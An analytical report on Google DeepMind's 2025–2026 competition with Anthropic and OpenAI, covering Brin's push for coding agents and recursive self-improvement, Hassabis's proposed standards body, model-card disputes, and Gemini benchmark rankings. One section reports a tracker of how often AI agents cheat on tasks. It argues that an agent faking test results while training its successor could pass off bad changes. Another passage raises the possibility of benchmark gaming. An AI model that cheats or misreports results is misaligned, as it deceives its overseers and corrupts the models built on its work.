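Brin returned to the subject in a second memo in spring 2026. He told DeepMind staff that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex tasks, according to a report by The Information that The Verge relays in *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic*. Google also set up a "strike team" under Sebastian Borgeaud, who had led the first and largest stage of Gemini's training. SavvyMonk's *What Google co-founder’s memo told DeepMind staff*, a newsletter summary of the same reporting, adds that the team reported to Kavukcuoglu and Brin and was to train models on Google's private code.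 Google couldn't release those models, but its engineers could use them to build the next Gemini. An internal leaderboard ranked teams by how much they used the company's coding tool, Jetski. The Information later reported that Google had made the strike team permanent and widened its work to tasks such as creating presentations.

In April, Brin spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall, just as Anthropic was pulling ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. He urged DeepMind to move faster, one of Cai's sources said. A source with knowledge of Brin's efforts told Cai that he used his standing as a founder to steer resources towards areas such as recursive self-improvement. Google declined to answer questions about his involvement. According to the summary of his AGI House talk in *Where Frontier AI Is Headed* (2026), Brin called himself a "rabble rouser" who pushed Kavukcuoglu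 and the Gemini team, and he admitted that Google had been late to focus on coding. He also thought people exaggerated how much his presence had helped.

By October Brin believed the self-improvement loop was starting. At a round table on the making of Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, he said that researchers and models were now building the next version together, and he cited Google's earlier Flash models as evidence. *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Vihan Jain, who leads the work on self-improvement for Gemini, wrote that teams training the models had begun to ask for time on Argon instead of chips. In November Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that self-improvement was a major reason for the quick release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop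 ran on its own and that he promised to keep people overseeing it.

Brin and Kavukcuoglu are using "recursive self-improvement" loosely. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, from The Information, distinguishes it from the help that AI already gives. Current agents can work for hours with little supervision and write low-level software that makes chips run models more efficiently. Researchers can also train a model on its own answers. In full recursive self-improvement, AI would repeatedly improve the processes that make it better, and might redesign its whole architecture without help. Google's leaders have described plenty of the help that AI already gives, but their four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of full recursive self-improvement, since a lab can also release several versions of one generation close together.

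### Google and Anthropic compared

If Brin's theory is right, the lab that gives AI most of its own work should have an advantage. Pichai told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. By spring 2026 the share was about half, compared with 70 to 100% at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SavvyMonk. That October, Google said in its safety report on Argon that agents wrote most of its production code but a person still had to review each change, 凤凰网 reports.

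Anthropic was further along. It disclosed in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The comparison is rough because companies can count AI-written code differently. Google also has decades of old software to maintain, so engineers at a younger company can hand nearly all their coding to AI sooner.

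The share of code that AI writes is also less interesting than the share of research and development it leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate deserves some caution because people supervised that work and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it. But if it is roughly right, AI at Anthropic was moving beyond coding into the rest of research, where the larger gains would have to come from. If code is the easiest part to hand over to AI, one would expect a wide gap between the two percentages.

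Google seems to be following the path that Brin described in February 2025, some distance behind a rival that took it sooner.

### What the first lab would gain

Brin does not seem to think the first to reach AGI would win everything. In May 2025 Kantrowitz asked him whether the game would be over once one company reached AGI. Brin answered that one company, country or other entity would get there first, but that he could imagine several coming through, because AI companies quickly follow each other's advances in what he called "a constant leapfrog".

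Leapfrogging is hard to reconcile with the takeoff in Brin's memo. Suppose two labs both double their research speed every six months, and one reaches each level six months before the other. The leader always works twice as fast, yet its lead never grows beyond six months. To pull away, it would have to use its head start to shorten its doubling time and keep rivals from copying what it learned. If Brin is right about leapfrogging, coming first might put Google ahead for only a few months, whereas in the takeoff he describes, a lab that is late on coding may never catch up. Google's recovery in autumn 2026 suggests that leads have been short so far.

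Hassabis sees a different value in being first. He told Kantrowitz that the first AGI systems must be "built reliably and safely", and that developers could then derive many other systems from them with the same safe design. On this view, the first lab sets the pattern for those that follow, which gives a careful lab a reason to race. But every lab can claim to be the careful one. The leading lab can also spend only as much extra time on safety as its lead allows, so a six-month lead would not be enough if safe design took a year longer than careless design.

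### Hassabis's plan for slowing down

Hassabis has worried about the race for as long as Brin has been urging staff to win it. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) appeared two weeks before Brin's first memo. McDowell reports that in 2026 Hassabis spoke of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs. In a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished, he said the two main threats were people misusing AI and people losing control of it.

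In July 2026, three weeks before he gave up running the lab, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argued that progress was outrunning understanding and that the field was not giving itself "the time and space" to get the next step right. As a remedy, he wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight.

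The body would define a frontier model by its scores on a regularly updated set of tests. At first, labs would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release to be checked for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

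Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, and that the other main lab leaders agreed with the idea at a high level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a government agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. The industry would pay for Hassabis's version and, at the start, help write its tests. That would bring in expertise but also give the labs influence over their own examiner. This is presumably why Hassabis wants independent members to be a majority of the board and the body to develop its own secret tests.

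A bigger gap in the plan is that a check before release doesn't cover what a model does inside the lab in the months before. Brin said in October that by the time the public saw the video about Argon, Google was already several models further on. In a self-improvement loop, those unreleased models do the important work, and only the slowdown clause would apply to them. Hassabis listed control of self-improving systems among the problems ahead, but his essay does not explain how a coordinated slowdown would work or who could order one.

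That same month in Dublin he called the year's hacking incidents involving AI "early warning shots" and warned that bigger ones could come within a year or two, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reports that he also wanted a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities. Asking for rules while competing hard is consistent, because a lab that slows down alone mostly loses its place. But this position makes Google's caution depend on an agreement that its rivals and the US government have yet to make. Until they do, the company's conduct is a better guide to how cautious it is than his calls for regulation.

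### Filters, safety reports and cheating

The Verge read Brin's complaint about "nanny products" as a push to remove Gemini's guardrails. He may have meant only that Gemini should stop refusing harmless questions, since such refusals make a chatbot worse without making it safer. Google had also embarrassed itself in 2024 when Gemini's image generator produced racially diverse Nazis. But the memo doesn't distinguish filters that block harmless requests, such as recipes, from those that block help with weapons, so staff who were under orders to hurry had to make that distinction themselves.

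A month later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes a model's safety tests and limits. In TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that Google would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, and outside experts called it sparse. TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reports that in August the lawmakers accused the company of breaking a pledge on openness it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

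The card was early by Google's reasoning, because the model didn't leave its experimental and preview stages until June. But members of the public were using the model within days, and labeling it "experimental" didn't reduce any risk to them. Hassabis's essay lists detailed model cards among the practices he wants frontier labs to adopt.

More recent evidence concerns the models themselves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

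| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI is racing as hard as anyone and had the lowest cheating rate, so speed does not make a high rate inevitable. Neon's result suggests that Google can build a model that cheats much less than 3.8 Flash, though Neon still cheated ten times as often as Astra.

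Cheating by AI agents matters more under Brin's plan than it would in an ordinary product. An agent that fakes a test result while helping to train its successor can pass off a bad change as an improvement, and later models then build on it, whereas faking a result for a customer spoils only that job. Google's reviewers would have to catch the bad change in code that AI now mostly writes, while Brin wants everything to go faster.

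## Where Gemini has ranked since 2025, and why Google fell behind in 2026

Brin wanted Google to catch up with the best AI labs and pass them. Outsiders usually judge its progress by two rankings, one based on people's votes and the other on test scores.

On LMArena, a website now called Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site converts their votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model rated d points above another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, or about 56% with a 40-point lead. Voters can tell whether an answer is clear and friendly, but few can check a proof or a long program. Companies can also tune a model to please voters. In April 2025 Meta took second place with a chatty version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released.

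Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index from nine tests in four equally weighted categories: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The main coding test has 132 tasks in real open-source software, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. The main office-work test gives each model a chess-style rating R, which the index converts to a score of (R − 500)/2000. A rating of 1,700 therefore counts as 60%, and because the test makes up 15% of the index, it adds nine points to the total.

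The index mostly covers text in English. It leaves out video generation, where Google's executives think the company is at the frontier, according to Cai. Scores also depend on how long a model is allowed to work on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one lab's model is better.

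Rankings leave out unreleased models, which is their most important omission for a race to AGI. A lab that is cautious about releasing models can look further behind than it is. Mills (2026) notes in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that OpenAI had recently scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra because of security problems. Brin said that Google was several models past Argon by October.

### From Gemini 2.5 to OpenAI's "code red"

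Google started 2025 needing to repair its reputation. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 had led the company to declare a "code red", as Nolan recalls. Google then rushed out a chatbot called Bard, whose first advertisement contained a mistake about astronomy. Gemini's image generator ran into trouble a year later.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025, restored much of Google's standing. It entered LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, in first place, about 40 points ahead of the next models. It also scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the best result at the time for a model without tools. But Google was already behind in coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, against 70.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

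OpenAI regained the lead that August with GPT-5. On 18 November Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which beat all its rivals, and the Gemini app was gaining users quickly. In early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own. He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. About ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 73 on the Intelligence Index, according to AIgazine's *AI Model Index Shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Leading*. Google had held the lead alone for about three weeks.

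In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version. GPT-5.2 scored 50 on it, Claude Opus 4.5 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* called the result a three-way tie.

Google led the index once more before its long decline, although Cai writes that it quickly fell behind after November. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February, scored 57, four points more than Claude Opus 4.6. It also cost less than half as much to run through the tests, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. But *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that it placed only seventh for coding on Arena.

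### The slide

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its score while other companies' models passed it. On 7 June it was fourth with 57.2, behind Claude Opus 4.8 (61.4), GPT-5.5 (60.2) and Claude Opus 4.7 (57.3), in a copy of the index published as MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's next model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was seventh. By late July, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top four places in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*.

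Google had planned to respond with Gemini 3.5 Pro, and at I/O in May it promised to release the model the following month. It missed that date and another in mid-July. Nolan counts three missed deadlines in all, and the model never came out. Cai's sources said that Google held it back because internal tests showed it still trailing rivals in areas such as coding. Google kept releasing its smaller Flash models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July (Google's *Release notes* (2026)). In August Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that 3.6 Flash was the strongest model Google had shipped. He placed it behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs, which made Google sixth or seventh among developers.

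Four of Cai's sources blamed Google's long-standing bureaucracy, which they said made it slower than smaller rivals to release models. This was in addition to the disagreements among project leaders and the shortage of chips.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that 3.5 Pro was late because Google had failed to make coding a priority. "They dropped the ball a little bit," one said. The engineer added that by the time a company notices such a mistake, it has lost months and the problem has become political. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

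Models' coding ability had become important to people who never write code. Anthropic used the technology behind its programming tool, Claude Code, to build Cowork, an agent that organises files and drafts documents. OpenAI was doing something similar with its coding tool, Codex. A lab with a weak coding model was therefore also at a disadvantage in selling office assistants.

Test results support the engineers. Terminal-Bench 4.0 measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 4%, judging from the 53-point improvement that Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports for its successor. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about seven months old by then, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but few tests show such a large gap between two generations.

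Google was also slow to release new models. Between February and late July, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 and OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, while Google released nothing above its Flash class.

Bureaucracy and disagreements probably didn't cause the slide on their own, since Google presumably had both when it led in November and February. Google's neglect of coding explains the timing better, because coding agents became much more important to the competition during those months. The organisational problems may have made that neglect harder to correct, since a company with many project leaders can be slow to agree on moving people and chips. Shazeer and Jumper left in June, too late to have started the slide.

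### The reorganisation of 5 August

Kavukcuoglu's rise began more than a year before Google replaced Hassabis. In June 2025 Pichai made him a senior vice president and chief AI architect, a new post reporting directly to Pichai (Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025)). Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. According to four of Cai's sources, he then became the main person shaping Gemini while some other DeepMind leaders lost influence. Hassabis had handed most of the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023.

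The changes of August 2026, which Pichai and Hassabis explained to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, made much of this official. Alongside his new posts, Hassabis would keep leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, and would advise on models and research. Kavukcuoglu still reported to Pichai and took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams serving developers.

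Nobody succeeded Hassabis as chief executive of the lab. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the lab's major decisions.

Pichai said he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping AGI. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Neither man blamed the late models in his message, though Pichai said Google had to "accelerate all this work". According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google said Jeff Dean's departure, announced the same day, was unconnected.

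Some staff and outsiders doubted that this was the full explanation. One engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to serious underperformance with a big reorganisation and by reallocating its computing power. Another said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, while Brin was "incredibly hands-on". A spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, thought the dispute was about strategy. He wrote that Google had to catch up in coding, while Hassabis considered other research, such as world models, more important to his long-term goal.

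The official and unofficial explanations can both be true. Hassabis had been moving away from daily management for years and wanted to work on AGI policy, and the delay of the flagship model would have made it easier to replace him.

Alphabet's shares fell on the news. They were down about 5% when Nolan (2026) reported it in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and Cai reports that they fell 4% for the day.

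Many employees learned of the change from the news. At a meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that daily work would stay the same but that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Staff saw this, and the decision not to appoint another chief executive, as a further loss of the independence DeepMind had tried to protect since Google bought it. One engineer called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Others feared that power was shifting from London to Mountain View and that Hassabis would eventually leave altogether. Google denied the shift and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom.

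Those fears were stronger because some employees were already in dispute with Google over military work. In April Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal in June. London staff began campaigning for a union in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. If DeepMind became an ordinary division of Google, its researchers could expect less say over military contracts.

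### Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, eight weeks after the reorganisation. Argon scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older model's score had fallen from 57 to 30 only because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. When Argon failed to answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 15% of the time, compared with 51% for Astra, and otherwise admitted that it didn't know. Argon used more than twice as much text as Astra to complete a task, but a launch discount made it cheaper.

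Google first gave Argon only to trusted cybersecurity partners and took part in the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release. Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some employees who had tried the model found it disappointing. Google called the report inaccurate. It released Argon more widely on 13 October.

Argon fell behind Astra in version 5 of the index, which was introduced on 27 October. The new version put more weight on tests whose questions or answers are secret, added a test of scientific research and replaced several others. Argon scored 50 and Astra 57, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. One possible explanation is that Google had tuned Argon for well-known tests, which is the sort of gaming that Artificial Analysis (2026) said it was trying to prevent when it added private tests in September. Another is that Argon was weaker at the kinds of work that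 version 5 added. The total scores aren't enough to tell which is right, but Argon's earlier tie with Astra was on one particular mix of tasks.

Gemini 4 Carbon put Google in first place the next day. It scored 59 on version 5, nine points more than Argon and one more than Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon led four of the nine tests, but not the coding tests or the main test of office work. Only selected users could try it until 10 November, when Google opened it to developers, businesses and the public, as Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced. Within about a week, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were both ahead of it.

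Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and made it public immediately. Neon scored 61, a point above Carbon's updated score, and ranked third behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It took about 21 minutes per task, compared with 36 for Carbon. Google had also closed the gap in coding, as measured by a separate index of coding agents. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon scored 59 on that index, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58, and that Neon cost about half as much as either, or less.

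| Date | Google model | Score | Rival's score | Index version | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | GPT-5.2: 73 | 3 | Public |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | GPT-5.2: 50 | 4.0 | Public |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | Claude Opus 4.6: 53 | 4 | Public preview |
| 7 June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | Claude Opus 4.8: 61 | 4 | Public preview |
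| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 | 4.3 | Selected users |
| 27 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 5 | Public |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 5 | Selected users |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 5 | Public |

Google improved by nine points from Argon to Carbon on version 5. Argon's 53 and Carbon's 59 come from different versions, so the six-point difference between them doesn't measure the improvement.

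The order at the top had probably not changed by early December. Google named Neon, Carbon and a third model, Hydrogen, in its summary of November announcements, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were still their makers' strongest public models.

### What caused the recovery

The reorganisation may not explain why Google's results improved so soon afterwards. Google had said before the changes that it was training Gemini 4, and in his message of 5 August Hassabis praised the "great progress" on the model. Kavukcuoglu had also overseen Gemini's development for more than a year by then, so he was in charge during both the decline and the recovery.

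Brin's coding campaign, which began in the spring, fits the dates better. Argon scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Coding should have improved if the campaign worked, but its effect is hard to separate from those of additional chips, a larger training run or ideas learned from rivals.

The new structure may have done more for the pace of releases. After more than seven months without a model above the Flash class, Google announced four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. An executive with the final say can settle an argument about whether a model is ready. But some of the four may have been nearly finished in August. The generation after Gemini 4 will be better evidence, if Google plans and trains it entirely under Kavukcuoglu.
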